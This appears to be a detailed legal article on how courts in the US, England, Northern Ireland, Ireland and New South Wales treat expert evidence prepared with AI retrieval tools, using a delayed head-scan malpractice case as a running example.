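| An expert adopts an AI conclusion | A doctor repeats the tool's estimate of the harm from the delay | Rule 702, applied to the tool as well |
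| A party offers AI output with no expert | A records clerk produces a printout stating that the scan was late | Unclear, and the reason for draft Rule 707 |

### What Rule 702 requires

The witness has to be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The side offering the opinion must also show the judge that each of the following is more likely than not:

- The expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury.
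- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- The testimony comes from reliable principles and methods.
- The opinion reliably applies those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

The "more likely than not" standard comes from older case law and entered the text of the rule only in 2023. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that many courts had treated these requirements as questions of weight. Furman, a federal judge in New York, chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. Since the amendment, a judge who doubts that an expert read enough of the literature should not admit the opinion simply because the jury can discount it.

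Suppose the patient's expert is an emergency physician who uses a RAG tool to find guidelines and studies published before the patient's visit in 2019. Her qualifications depend on her medical career, and she does not need software expertise if the tool only finds papers that she then reads.

A medical expert's opinion draws on the patient's notes and scans as well as the literature, and a retrieval tool mainly affects the literature. The expert can show that the literature she relied on is sufficient by stating what she searched for, over which dates and in which corpus, and by comparing the results with a second search. If a medical librarian finds 15 relevant papers in PubMed and the tool found only 12 of them, its recall against that list is 80%, and the expert should read the other three. Rule 702 sets no minimum percentage. Missing three minor papers would probably do little harm, but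 missing the leading opposing study could get the opinion excluded.

Her method is to identify the guidance in force in 2019, compare it with how emergency departments worked in practice, and explain why any contrary evidence does not change her view. Doctors reason this way without AI, and using software to find the papers changes that reasoning little. Where she relies on experience, she has to explain how it leads to her conclusion and why it is enough to support it. Furman quotes this requirement from the committee's note to the 2000 amendment.

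Misgrounding is most likely to cause trouble when the expert applies her method to the patient. Consulting guidelines is a sound method, but she would apply it unreliably if she used a time limit written for head injuries for a patient with no head injury.

### The Daubert factors

Federal judges assess the reliability of expert testimony using factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. The factors are whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

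| Factor | The tool only finds papers | The doctor adopts the tool's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Repeat the search elsewhere and count what the tool missed | Compare the tool's estimates with real outcomes in similar patients |
| Peer review | Journals reviewed the papers she read | Journals published studies validating the tool for this use |
| Error rate | Share of relevant papers missed | Size and frequency of wrong estimates |
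| Standards | Recorded search terms and date limits, and full reading of each paper | Fixed model version, settings and instructions |
| General acceptance | Whether doctors commonly find literature this way | Whether specialists use the tool to estimate this kind of harm |

In 1999, in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael*, the Supreme Court extended the judge's duty to all expert testimony, including testimony based on experience, and let judges choose which factors fit the testimony. An emergency physician's opinion about what colleagues did in 2019 has no known error rate, so a court would look more at her experience and reasons.

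In *Daubert*, the Court also told judges to focus on methods rather than conclusions. It added in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) that a judge may exclude an opinion if only the expert's own word connects it to the data. The figure "within six hours" could therefore be accurate but inadmissible if the doctor's only basis for it is that the tool produced it.

### Which error rate counts

A lawyer could ask for the error rate of the product as a whole, of the model version the expert used, or of the particular task. The overall rate is the easiest to find and usually the least informative. Suppose that a maker tests its product on 1,000 medical questions, of which 50 concern guidance that has since changed. The product gets 15 of those 50 wrong and 35 of the other 950. Its overall error rate is 5%, but its rate on earlier guidance, which is what the court needs in a case about 2019, is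 30%. (The figures are invented, but Guan and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested GPT-5 on current and earlier guidelines.)

Makers often update their products, so a test of last year's model may be a poor guide to the accuracy of the one the expert used. A maker can also change the corpus or the search without renaming the model. The most useful test is therefore one that used the same version as the expert, on similar questions.

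The type of error that matters also depends on how the expert used the tool. If a doctor reads every paper she cites, the tool's rate of invented citations is almost irrelevant because she would notice that a paper does not exist. Reading those papers won't reveal the ones the tool missed, so missed papers are the error to measure. If she adopts a number from the tool, the court needs to know how often such numbers are wrong and by how much.

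Often no suitable accuracy figure exists for an AI tool. This is a modest problem if an expert used the tool for a literature search, since she can run another search, but a serious one if she adopted a number it produced. The tool's maker may hold the only relevant data. According to National Law Review, a hearing under the proposed Rule 707 would probably require error rates, validation studies and the composition of the training data, and courts may exclude a tool's output if its vendor refuses to disclose them, however accurate the output is in practice.

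### What an expert may rely on under Rule 703

Rule 703 lets experts base opinions on facts or data that they observed or learned from others. The material need not be admissible if experts in the field would reasonably rely on that kind of material in forming an opinion on the subject. A journal article is normally hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it states is true. But doctors reasonably rely on journal articles, so a medical expert can base an opinion on one, whether she found it with a RAG tool or in a library.

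An AI summary is harder to classify. Many US physicians consult OpenEvidence daily, according to its maker, which is some evidence that doctors rely on such summaries. But common reliance is not necessarily reasonable. An expert with weeks to write a report has less reason to skip the underlying paper than a doctor with a patient waiting, so it is safer for the expert to rely on the paper itself.

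If the material is inadmissible, the side calling the expert can show it to the jury only if its value in helping the jury evaluate the opinion substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect. This stops a party from using an expert mainly to read a chatbot's answer to the jury. Rule 703 is much looser than the source requirement that Ishihara and colleagues derive from Japanese procedure, because it depends on professional practice and not on whether both parties could consult the source beforehand.

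The Supreme Court complicated this rule for criminal cases in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024). The Court held that an expert can violate the defendant's right to confront witnesses by telling the jury what another analyst's forensic report found in order to support the expert's own opinion. Furman reports that lower courts disagree about whether the expert may still rely on such a report without disclosing it, and that most appear to think the expert may not. The committee postponed any amendment to Rule 703 because the Supreme Court will probably settle the question. *Smith* does not restrict experts in civil negligence cases, because the right to confront witnesses belongs to criminal defendants.

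### When the expert adopts an AI conclusion

Suppose the tool's output also includes a figure for how much the fourteen-hour wait reduced the patient's chance of a full recovery, say 25 percentage points, and the expert puts it in her report. If the figure comes from a study of similar patients, she can read the study and defend the figure herself. If the model combined several papers in a way she cannot reconstruct, Rule 702 requires evidence that the model does this reliably. She may not be qualified to give that evidence, and the patient's lawyer might need a second expert who understands the software.

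Doctors rely on scanners without being able to explain the physics, but engineers and radiologists have tested scanners extensively for the purposes that doctors use them for, and someone could explain those tests to a court. A specialised program that predicts recovery after a brain bleed could meet the same standard if researchers had validated it on patients like the one in the case. A general chatbot's estimate would have no such support unless someone had tested the chatbot on that task.

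Whether an expert is using a tool to search or adopting its conclusions depends on what the expert reads. A doctor who cites a paper after reading only the tool's summary has adopted the tool's conclusion about what the paper found, even if she thinks of the tool as a search engine. She could fix this by reading the paper before she signs the report.

### AI output with no expert

Rule 702 governs expert testimony, and it is not clear that the rule applies when no expert testifies. Furman gives the example of facial recognition evidence presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, says that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

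In a medical case, a records clerk might load the patient's file into a summariser and print a statement that a delay in emergency treatment departed from the standard of care. Rule 902(13) lets a party authenticate computer output with a written certificate instead of a live witness. The certificate helps establish that the printout came from the program, but not that the program can judge emergency care well.

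Even if a court admitted the printout, it might not be enough to win the case. Patients suing for malpractice generally need expert testimony to establish the standard of care, unless the mistake is obvious to anyone. The gap in the rules is therefore probably less dangerous in malpractice cases than in criminal trials, where a face match may be an important part of the evidence.

### How draft Rule 707 stalled

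The committee proposed a new rule that would apply the tests of Rule 702 to machine output offered without an expert. It decided against amending Rule 702 itself, which had just changed and covers experts of every kind. The Judicial Conference, the policy-making body of the federal courts, published the draft in August 2025 in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2025) and invited comments until 16 February 2026.

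Nobody had commented on the draft rule by the committee's meeting on 5 November 2025, but the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) later counted more than 70 written comments and heard testimony at two hearings in January. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) reported that lawyers at the hearing on 15 January were sceptical.

Many commenters objected to the phrase "machine-generated evidence". Above the Law pointed out that a calculator is a machine and that spreadsheets also generate numbers for use in court. Commenters also disagreed about whether AI output should ever be admitted without an expert to lay the foundation for it.

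On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to proceed with the rule for now. It preferred a revised draft but did not release it for comment, because it wanted technology experts to examine it first, in the autumn. U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), the judiciary's next set of proposals, was published that August and covered two evidence rules, 104 and 902. The change to Rule 104 would add the "more likely than not" standard to the general rule on admissibility, so the standard would also apply to AI evidence, but the change would not define what makes an AI system reliable.

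### The revised draft, clause by clause

| Clause | What it would do |
|---|---|
| (a) Reliability | Apply the four tests of Rule 702 to an AI product that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it |
| (b) Expert foundation | Ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, but allow other proof in exceptional circumstances |
| (c) Notice | Require reasonable notice to the other side, so that it has a fair chance to respond |
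| (d) Judicial notice | Exempt facts that a court may accept without proof under Rule 201 |
| (e) Definition | Limit the rule to systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people |

Clause (a) would stop a party from avoiding Rule 702 by not calling an expert. The clerk's printout would have to rest on enough of the patient's records, come from a reliable process and apply that process reliably to this patient. The draft committee note, which explains the rule to judges, lists matters to consider, including whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether the output is reproducible, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to the system.

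A RAG product's output might be hard to reproduce. Copilot's figures varied between computers in *Weber*, and a live corpus can change between the report and the trial. A developer could reduce the problem by keeping a copy of the model version, the corpus and the retrieved passages.

The word "ordinarily" in clause (b) is a compromise between commenters who wanted to require an expert every time and those who thought good test results could be enough. The note's examples of proof other than expert testimony are convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate. Under the note, courts should usually exclude output if nobody can explain how the system reached it, though an expert might overcome the problem by describing the system's training and showing that the system is seldom wrong. This standard is hard for language models to meet because their developers cannot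 fully explain individual answers.

Clause (b) also has a gap. The expert has to satisfy the judge before trial, but the party could then present the output to the jury without calling the expert. The opponent could challenge the output with other evidence but would have nobody to cross-examine. The note suggests that the judge warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it, but a warning seems a weak substitute for questioning a witness.

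Clause (c) requires notice but does not specify how many days. In a medical case, the hospital would need time to find someone who could test the software, so notice given only a few days before trial would be unlikely to count as a fair chance to respond. Clause (d) will seldom matter in negligence cases, where the standard of care is usually in dispute.

Clause (e) takes its definition from a 2020 Act of Congress. The definition excludes an ordinary calculator but may be too broad, since a spreadsheet that projects a patient's future earnings makes predictions for an objective that a person has set. It may also be too narrow, because a program that turns medical records into a chronology does not obviously predict, recommend or decide anything, even if it is built on a language model. That would be a problem if the chronology also stated an opinion, such as that the scan came too late.

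### Is a new rule needed?

According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Justice Department argued that the draft rule was unnecessary because Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and the draft addressed speculative future needs. Rule 702 clearly does cover AI evidence when an expert testifies. The department's argument is less convincing when no expert does, because the rule refers throughout to a witness, and a party could argue that a printout is not testimony. Judges could differ on whether to reject that argument and apply the rule's tests by analogy.

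The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule for a similar reason. It argued that AI outputs often function like expert testimony, so parties should not be able to use them to avoid the safeguards that apply to human experts (American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*).

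The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, supported the rule's aim but urged the committee to reject the text. It argued that the rule would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable and insufficient evidence. Parties could indeed read a rule for evidence offered "without an expert witness" as encouragement to avoid paying for an expert.

However, no federal rule clearly excludes AI output offered without an expert, and the draft would only add conditions. The foundation is concerned about how lawyers would behave, which nobody can measure before a rule exists. It was also commenting on the 2025 text. The revised draft ordinarily requires an expert before trial, so it offers a much smaller saving.

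Some supporters of regulation objected to the reliance on Rule 702. A submission in the hearing packet of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) argued that judges should not have to adapt vocabulary written for human experts to models and algorithms. It called for separate standards for machine opinions, even if the committee needed longer to write them. But the same output could then face different tests depending on whether a doctor or a clerk presented it. The list of considerations in the revised note addresses some of the criticism without creating different tests.

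Bellin would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Witnesses generally cannot repeat what another person told them, and under this proposal they could not repeat what a chatbot told them either, unless an exception applied. Furman's committee thinks the hearsay rule fits AI poorly because its remedy is cross-examination, which is impossible with an AI system. Courts also exclude statements by people who never come to court for questioning, which weakens this objection. But the existing exceptions depend mostly on why a person would be likely to tell the truth, and a judge could not use them to assess how often a program misreads a scan. Bellin's proposal suits a casual chatbot answer better than the output of a tested medical device.

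### After the October 2026 meeting

The committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a group that represents corporate and defence interests, describes the plan in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* as a symposium on whether Rule 707 and Rule 901(c), a separate draft on deepfakes, were necessary. Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) describes an opening panel on deepfakes, at which OpenAI's policy counsel doubted that there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images.

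Deepfakes raise a different issue from AI opinions. Grossman and Grimm (2025), in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence*, separate evidence that everyone knows AI produced from evidence that one side suspects AI has faked. Draft Rule 901(c) would deal with suspected fakes. A hospital that challenged a patient's video would first need enough evidence to support a finding that AI had fabricated it. The patient would then have to show that the video was more likely than not authentic. The need for this rule is uncertain. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey in early 2026, only 15 reported a deepfake challenge, though the survey could not count fakes that nobody noticed.

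The committee does not appear to have announced a decision on Rule 707 after the meeting. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. A revived rule would still take years, because it would need another round of comments, approval by the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and then review by Congress. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years, until mid-2029 at the earliest.

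No state appears to have adopted an equivalent of Rule 707 either. Bellin writes that the states have been unable to agree on a solution. The Colorado Supreme Court's *Agenda* (2025) lists the federal draft for the evidence committee's December 2025 meeting and schedules the next meeting for 4 December 2026.

Until a rule takes effect, a party seeking to exclude AI output can ask the judge to apply the tests of Rule 702 by analogy, or rely on Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence whose risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. A party that wants to use AI output would be wise to call an expert who can defend it.

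## What experts must disclose, seek permission for and keep

A doctor who wants to use a RAG tool for an expert report faces different rules in different courts. New South Wales requires permission first. England and Wales is moving towards requiring a declaration in the report, and Northern Ireland has just adopted its own rules. US federal courts have no special procedure for experts who use AI, so opposing parties have to find out about its use through the general rules on expert evidence.

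| Court | Before writing | In the report | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | Get the court's leave to use generative AI for the content | Identify the parts that drew on AI and attach an account of how | Answer questions on the attached record |
| England and Wales (proposed) | No permission needed | Declare AI that generated or influenced the substance | Answer written questions and cross-examination |
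| Northern Ireland (from 6 January 2027) | No permission needed | Verify AI material and make a declaration | Disclose the use and the checks if the court directs |
| US federal courts | No general rule on permission | Give the reasons for the opinion and the facts or data considered | Answer questions under oath and perhaps hand over prompts |

### Permission in New South Wales

The Supreme Court of New South Wales's practice note SC Gen 23, which took effect in February 2025, bars experts from using generative AI to draft or prepare the content of any part of a report without the court's leave. The application must identify the program and its version, the proposed use, the expected benefit and the documents the expert wants to feed into it. Experts who get leave must disclose which parts of the report drew on AI, and keep and attach a record of how they used the program, including the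 prompts.

If experts must seek permission first, a judge can stop them from uploading a patient's records to an unsuitable product. A declaration in the finished report comes too late to prevent the leak.

Leave is less useful as a test of reliability, because the judge has to decide before the tool has produced anything. A product that seemed suitable when leave was granted may later cite a source that does not support its claim, so the other side needs the record as well. It is also unclear how far the rule reaches. Suppose a doctor asks a RAG tool for studies on scan times, reads them all and writes the whole report herself. The search still influenced which studies she discusses, and a strict judge might call that using AI to prepare the content, so a cautious expert would ask for leave.

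### The proposed English declaration

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, first proposed a rule on experts' use of AI in an interim report in February 2026. Kennedys' *AI and the expectations for expert witnesses* summarises that version, which would have required experts to explain any use of AI beyond transcription and other administrative work, and to name the tools.

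The final report, published at the end of October, would instead require experts to make a specific declaration when AI has generated or influenced the substantive content of their report, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The declaration would need enough detail for the evidence to be "scrutinised and tested effectively by opposing parties and the court" (quoted in Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"*, 2026). Carolino (2026) explains in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* that the working group's reasons were transparency and a level playing field between the parties. The group decided against making parties apply for permission to use AI.

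The Council also wants good-practice guidelines on AI added to the 2014 guidance on instructing experts, according to the Expert Witness Institute (EWI), a professional body.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who helped to lead the working group, described the likely contents of the declaration at a conference for expert witnesses in November. She expects that it may cover the method and confirm that AI was appropriate for the purpose, but will name the tool only in exceptional cases (Jacqueline So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*).

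An expert who used RAG should name the tool. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI search different collections, so an opponent who doesn't know which one the expert used cannot tell whether the search could have found the leading study on the other side. The working group stressed that its concern was the result of using AI and not the tool, but it was discussing witnesses of fact. Their evidence has to be in their own words, and the choice of software makes little difference to that. An expert's evidence depends on what he or she has read, which the choice of tool can affect.

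The word "influenced" will also cause trouble. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers worry it could cover even routine preparation and research. They were discussing witness statements, but the proposal for experts uses the same word. Asking instead whether AI produced a significant part of the report would be worse, because a single sentence in a 40-page report, such as one stating that fourteen hours was too long to wait for a scan, may decide the case.

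The recommendations are not binding yet. They are with the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, according to Keers in *Where the burden falls, Northern Ireland's new AI Practice Direction* (1 December 2026). The committee does not appear to have published a draft rule or a timetable. Smith still urged experts to start disclosing at once, and warned that those who don't may face searching questions in cross-examination. She also advised them to raise AI with the solicitor when they accept the work, even if their instructions don't mention it.

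English judges can already act on undisclosed or excessive use of AI. In *Cornwall Council v M*, a 2026 family case, an independent social worker had used Microsoft Copilot for a parenting assessment and several other reports. The judge could not give the evidence much weight after finding that AI had influenced a significant part of it, according to So.

### Northern Ireland and Ireland

Northern Ireland has moved faster, with a practice direction that its Lady Chief Justice signed on 23 November 2026. It applies from 6 January 2027 to civil cases at every level of court, including those already under way. Keers, a barrister, notes that witnesses and experts must make the new declarations, while people who prepare pleadings and submissions have express duties to verify those documents.

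Everyone who relies on AI material must first review and verify it independently, and checking it with another AI system does not count (Irish Legal News, *NI*). This restriction is sensible because automated checkers often misjudge claims, but experts should still be able to use software to choose which citations to read first. The court may also direct an expert to disclose whether and how extensively they used AI, and whether anyone verified the result. An expert who breaks the rules risks exclusion of the evidence, an order for costs or referral to a professional regulator.

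The Irish High Court's direction, HC 142, has applied since 1 September 2026. It covers experts as well as lawyers and parties, and requires verification of any material created with generative AI, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court practice direction imposes verification requirement on use of generative AI*. McNicholas (2026) explains in *AI in High Court Documents* that the direction followed *Guerin v O'Doherty*, a Court of Appeal case in which AI-generated submissions cited authorities that do not exist. He tells experts in clinical negligence claims that they remain professionally responsible for their reports even if they used generative AI to help with the work.

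### The Academy of Experts guidance

Court rules mostly leave experts to decide which uses of AI are safe. The Academy of Experts, a professional body based in London, published guidance in January 2026 that divides uses into low-risk, high-risk and prohibited. Kennedys recommends the guidance to experts and the lawyers who instruct them.

The case of the delayed head scan shows how such a classification might work. (These examples are illustrations and do not come from the guidance.)

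| Level | Example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Transcribing the doctor's own dictated notes in a secure product | Read the transcript against the recording |
| High risk | Searching for guidance on scan times, or summarising 1,000 pages of records | Open every source, and check the summary against the records |
| Prohibited | Letting the tool decide whether fourteen hours was a breach of duty | None, because the opinion has to be the expert's own |

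The risk can change with the facts. A transcription error that turns "no sudden onset" into "sudden onset" would reverse the history on which the case depends. Summarising is also riskier than it looks, because an expert who checks every line of a summary will catch false entries but not omissions. The expert therefore needs to read at least the records from the disputed hours in full.

In a 2025 survey by Bond Solon, a company that trains expert witnesses, 14% of respondents said they would accept a case in which the solicitor insisted on supplying an AI-generated draft report (Kennedys' *AI*). Even if the expert agreed with every sentence, the solicitor would have chosen the questions, the sources and the conclusion, and the expert would find it very hard to show that they had reached the opinion independently.

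### Federal Civil Rule 26

American lawyers can learn a lot about an expert's work without any rule on AI. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26, an expert whom a party hires to testify must give a written report with all their opinions, the reasons for them, and the facts or data "considered" in forming them. "Considered" is broader than "relied on", so it includes a study supporting the other side that the expert finds through a RAG tool, reads and rejects.

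The same rule protects drafts of the report, in any form, and communications between the expert and the lawyer who hired him or her. The protection for communications does not cover three subjects: the expert's pay, facts or data that the lawyer supplied and the expert considered, and assumptions that the lawyer supplied and the expert relied on.

Prompts do not fit neatly into either category. Suppose that the doctor in the head scan case holds one long conversation with a RAG tool:

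- She asks for studies of delayed scans published before 2019. This is part of her method, and the other side has a strong claim to see it.
- She pastes in a paragraph of her report and asks for a clearer version. This exchange contains a draft, so she has a good argument that it is protected.
- She pastes in an email from the patient's lawyer and asks for a summary. The email is probably protected, except for any facts she considered or assumptions she relied on.

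A court could order the expert to produce the first exchange and black out most of the others. She would save everyone trouble by keeping her research and drafting in separate conversations.

The 2010 committee note to the rule also helps opponents, because it explains that they may still ask about the expert's communications with anyone other than the lawyers on the expert's side. A chatbot is not a person, but it would be odd if an expert had to reveal questions put to a colleague by telephone but not the same questions typed into a chatbot. The federal court in Connecticut reached a similar result when it ordered disclosure of the prompts behind Oreskes's testimony, because the prompts had determined which documents she read. Other federal courts do not have to follow that ruling, and state courts have their own rules on drafts and communications.

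### What *Heppner* decides about privilege

Some lawyers might hope to protect an expert's prompts through privilege, which allows certain communications to be withheld from the other side. A federal judge in New York made this harder in *United States v. Heppner* (February 2026), but the decision is narrower than it may first appear.

Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with fraud, used Anthropic's Claude on his own initiative to prepare documents about his possible defence, and later gave them to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not cover the documents, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy gave Heppner no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. Sending them to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Work-product protection, which covers material prepared for litigation, did not apply either, because the lawyers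 had not asked for the documents and the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy.

The decision does not settle what happens when a lawyer directs the use of AI, though Rakoff suggested that the software might then function somewhat like a professional working for the lawyer. The case also did not involve an expert witness or a product whose contract promises confidentiality, and Civil Rule 26 did not apply because the case was criminal. In the same month, in the civil case *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected a self-represented plaintiff's ChatGPT material as work product. The judge reasoned that typing something into a program does not disclose it to an opponent.

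Privilege may matter less for testifying experts than this debate suggests, because they must disclose the facts or data they considered even if a confidential business product might keep their research from the public. Experts should therefore write every research prompt assuming that the opposing lawyer will read it.

### Putting medical records into a tool

An expert in a negligence case usually receives the patient's complete records. Pasting them into a consumer chatbot sends them to a company that, depending on its terms, may keep them, let staff review them or use them to train later models. The expert generally cannot undo this. Deleting the conversation may leave copies in logs and backups and, in a RAG product, in the index of passages and vectors that the software built from the file.

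The expert may also break the law or a court order. In the United States, a hospital that releases records for a lawsuit may rely on a qualified protective order under the federal health privacy rules. The order bars the parties from using the records for anything except the litigation and requires them to return or destroy every copy afterwards. An expert cannot comply if a software company holds a copy on its own terms. Experts working for a hospital's lawyers may also need a business associate agreement with the software company, the contract those privacy rules require before an outside firm handles patients' data. In the UK, data protection law treats health information as especially sensitive and requires a contract with any company that processes it on the expert's behalf.

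A suitable agreement would at least forbid training on the records, limit how long the company keeps them, restrict who can see them and require deletion on request, including from the index. Whether a product can meet these terms is unrelated to its accuracy, so an expert has to check both.

Even with the name removed, a rare illness, a hospital and an admission date can together identify a patient, particularly after press coverage of the lawsuit. Removing the dates as well would make the file much less useful, because the tool needs them to work out which guideline was in force and how long the patient waited. For a question about the literature, the expert seldom needs to upload the records at all and can ask something that contains nothing about the patient, such as "How soon did emergency departments scan adults with a sudden severe headache in 2019?"

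The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *Practice and procedure update* (2026) announces a direction that covers private experts and lists confidentiality among its principles. According to So, Smith similarly wants experts to establish at the outset whether data protection or intellectual property rules prevent them from using AI.

### A record that an opponent can test

To test a report prepared with RAG, the opposing party needs to be able to trace each important statement to the search that produced it. A declaration that the expert "used AI for research and checked the results" would give that party almost no useful information.

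| Item | What the expert should save | What an opponent could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Name, model version if shown, settings and standing instructions | Whether any published test covers this version |
| Date | Date and time of each search | Whether the maker has since changed the model or the sources |
| Prompts | Every question in order, including abandoned ones, and any uploaded files | Whether the wording invited one answer |
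| Corpus | The collections searched, their last update and any filters | Whether the main opposing study was there to find |
| Passages retrieved | Full text, source and rank | Whether they support the statements in the report |
| Passages rejected | What the software cut and what the expert discarded, with reasons | Whether the report leaves out contrary evidence |
| Checks | Who opened each source, when, and what they corrected | Whether a person actually read it |

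The rejected passages are the easiest item to overlook and may be the most valuable. Suppose that the patient's expert in the head scan case asks a RAG tool how soon the hospital should have scanned him. The search finds 20 candidate passages and the software passes the best five to the model, which cites three. The expert reads all three, confirms that they support a limit of six hours, and cites them in her report. (The numbers are invented.)

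An opponent who checks only the report will find three real, relevant and correctly described sources. With the full record, the hospital's expert can also read the other 17 passages. If two of those describe a longer wait as acceptable when the headache came on gradually, they could matter a great deal, because the emergency notes record only "headache since this morning". The patient's expert would then have to respond, and she may have a good answer, such as a witness who saw the headache start suddenly.

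Saving the passages also matters more than being able to repeat the search. If the hospital's expert runs the same question a year later and gets only 16 of the same 20 passages, the cause may be a new model or an updated corpus rather than anything the patient's expert did. The saved text still shows what the search had given her when she formed her opinion.

Many products do not display the passages they cut. When a product does not, the expert should record this and run a second search in an ordinary database such as PubMed, so that the opponent has something to compare the results with. If a product provides its own log, as Deep Research does, the log is better than screenshots, because an expert can easily leave out an awkward one. Even a complete log cannot rule out that the expert tried other questions on another account.

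The expert should store the record in the case file and not rely on the software company to keep it. The company may delete old conversations, and the agreement on medical records may require it to.

### Objections to disclosure

Experts have some reason to fear that disclosing their use of AI will hurt them. An expert who discloses using it for a careful literature search may spend an hour answering questions about hallucinations, while a rival who doesn't disclose the same use avoids them. In the 2025 survey, 20% of respondents had used AI in their work as experts (Bond Solon's *Civil Justice Council consults on new rules governing the use of AI*). The survey's explanation for the low figure was fear of inviting criticism. The true figure may be higher if that fear also kept some respondents from reporting their use.

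The English proposal would not entirely solve this. If experts declare AI use only when it influenced the substance of a report, silence may mean that the expert used no AI or decided that the use did not count. Requiring every expert to say whether they used AI would be fairer. Cautious users would no longer stand out for mentioning AI, and dishonest ones would have to sign a false statement and risk contempt proceedings. Judges could also help by treating a well-documented search as a reason to trust a report more. Experts probably want clarity more than secrecy, since 89% of those surveyed wanted specific guidance (Kennedys).

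The burden on trials is a more serious problem. Suppose that each side's expert runs 60 searches and saves 20 passages from each. Reading all 2,400 passages at two minutes each would take 80 hours. Most of that time would be wasted, because the parties will agree on much of the medicine. If they disagree about only six statements, and each came from one search, only 120 passages are relevant, and reading those would take four hours.

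Disclosure could work in two steps. The expert's report would include a short declaration of the product used, the dates, the purpose and the sources searched, and the expert would keep the full record. The other side could then ask for the part of the record behind a disputed statement, and if the expert refused, the judge would decide. Northern Ireland's rules are fairly close to this, since the court there can order further disclosure when fairness requires it. The weakness is that the other side has to know what to ask for, and a vague declaration won't help them work that out. A party that can't afford its own expert may not know what to ask for even when the declaration is good.

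The last objection is that AI will soon be part of all software, so every expert will tick the same box and judges will stop paying attention to it. This is already partly true. PubMed uses machine learning to rank its results, and word processors offer to rewrite sentences. A rule requiring experts to disclose only whether they had "used AI" would soon be useless.

A rule can require experts to declare what the software did. An opponent has good reason to know whether it chose the studies the expert read, supplied a figure or proposed a conclusion, but not whether it corrected the spelling. Medical researchers already publish the databases, search terms and dates behind a systematic review (a study that tries to find all the evidence on a question), whether or not their software involved AI. Expert witnesses could do the same for any search on which an opinion depends. The declaration would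 remain useful even if every search tool contained a language model, because two experts with the same tool can ask it different questions.

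## When lawyers, doctors and experts are liable

An expert who declares every use of AI and saves every search can still sign a report that contains a wrong answer. A court or professional regulator can act on the expert's conduct alone, but a client or patient seeking compensation has to prove that the mistake caused a loss.

| | What a court can do | What a client or patient can do | What a regulator can do |
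|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Impose costs or a fine, remove the lawyer from the case, or punish contempt | Sue if a competent lawyer would have got a better result | Discipline the lawyer without proof of loss |
| Doctor | Decide a claim that the patient brings | Sue if substandard care caused harm | Restrict or end the doctor's right to practise |
| Expert | Exclude the evidence, order costs or punish contempt | Sue in England, but often not in the United States | Discipline the expert as a member of a profession |

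### Lawyers' duty to check

In July 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies existing professional rules to generative AI (GAI). Under the opinion, lawyers must check what they file, and firms must set policies for their staff. The amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", as quoted by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. That wording might allow a lawyer to check a specialist product less than a general chatbot. But the opinion does not bind courts, and judges have been stricter about citations. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), Sixth Circuit judges wrote that lawyers must carefully examine every citation, and that the risks remain even when a trusted legal company supplies the tool.

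The leading English decision is the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). It requires lawyers who use AI for research to check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research.

The court considered two cases of actual or suspected AI use. In one, a barrister acting for a homeless man cited a judgment that does not exist, using the reference number of a dispute about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the Housing Act requires a council to provide interim accommodation during a review, when the section only permits it. The second error is harder to catch because the Act and the section are real.

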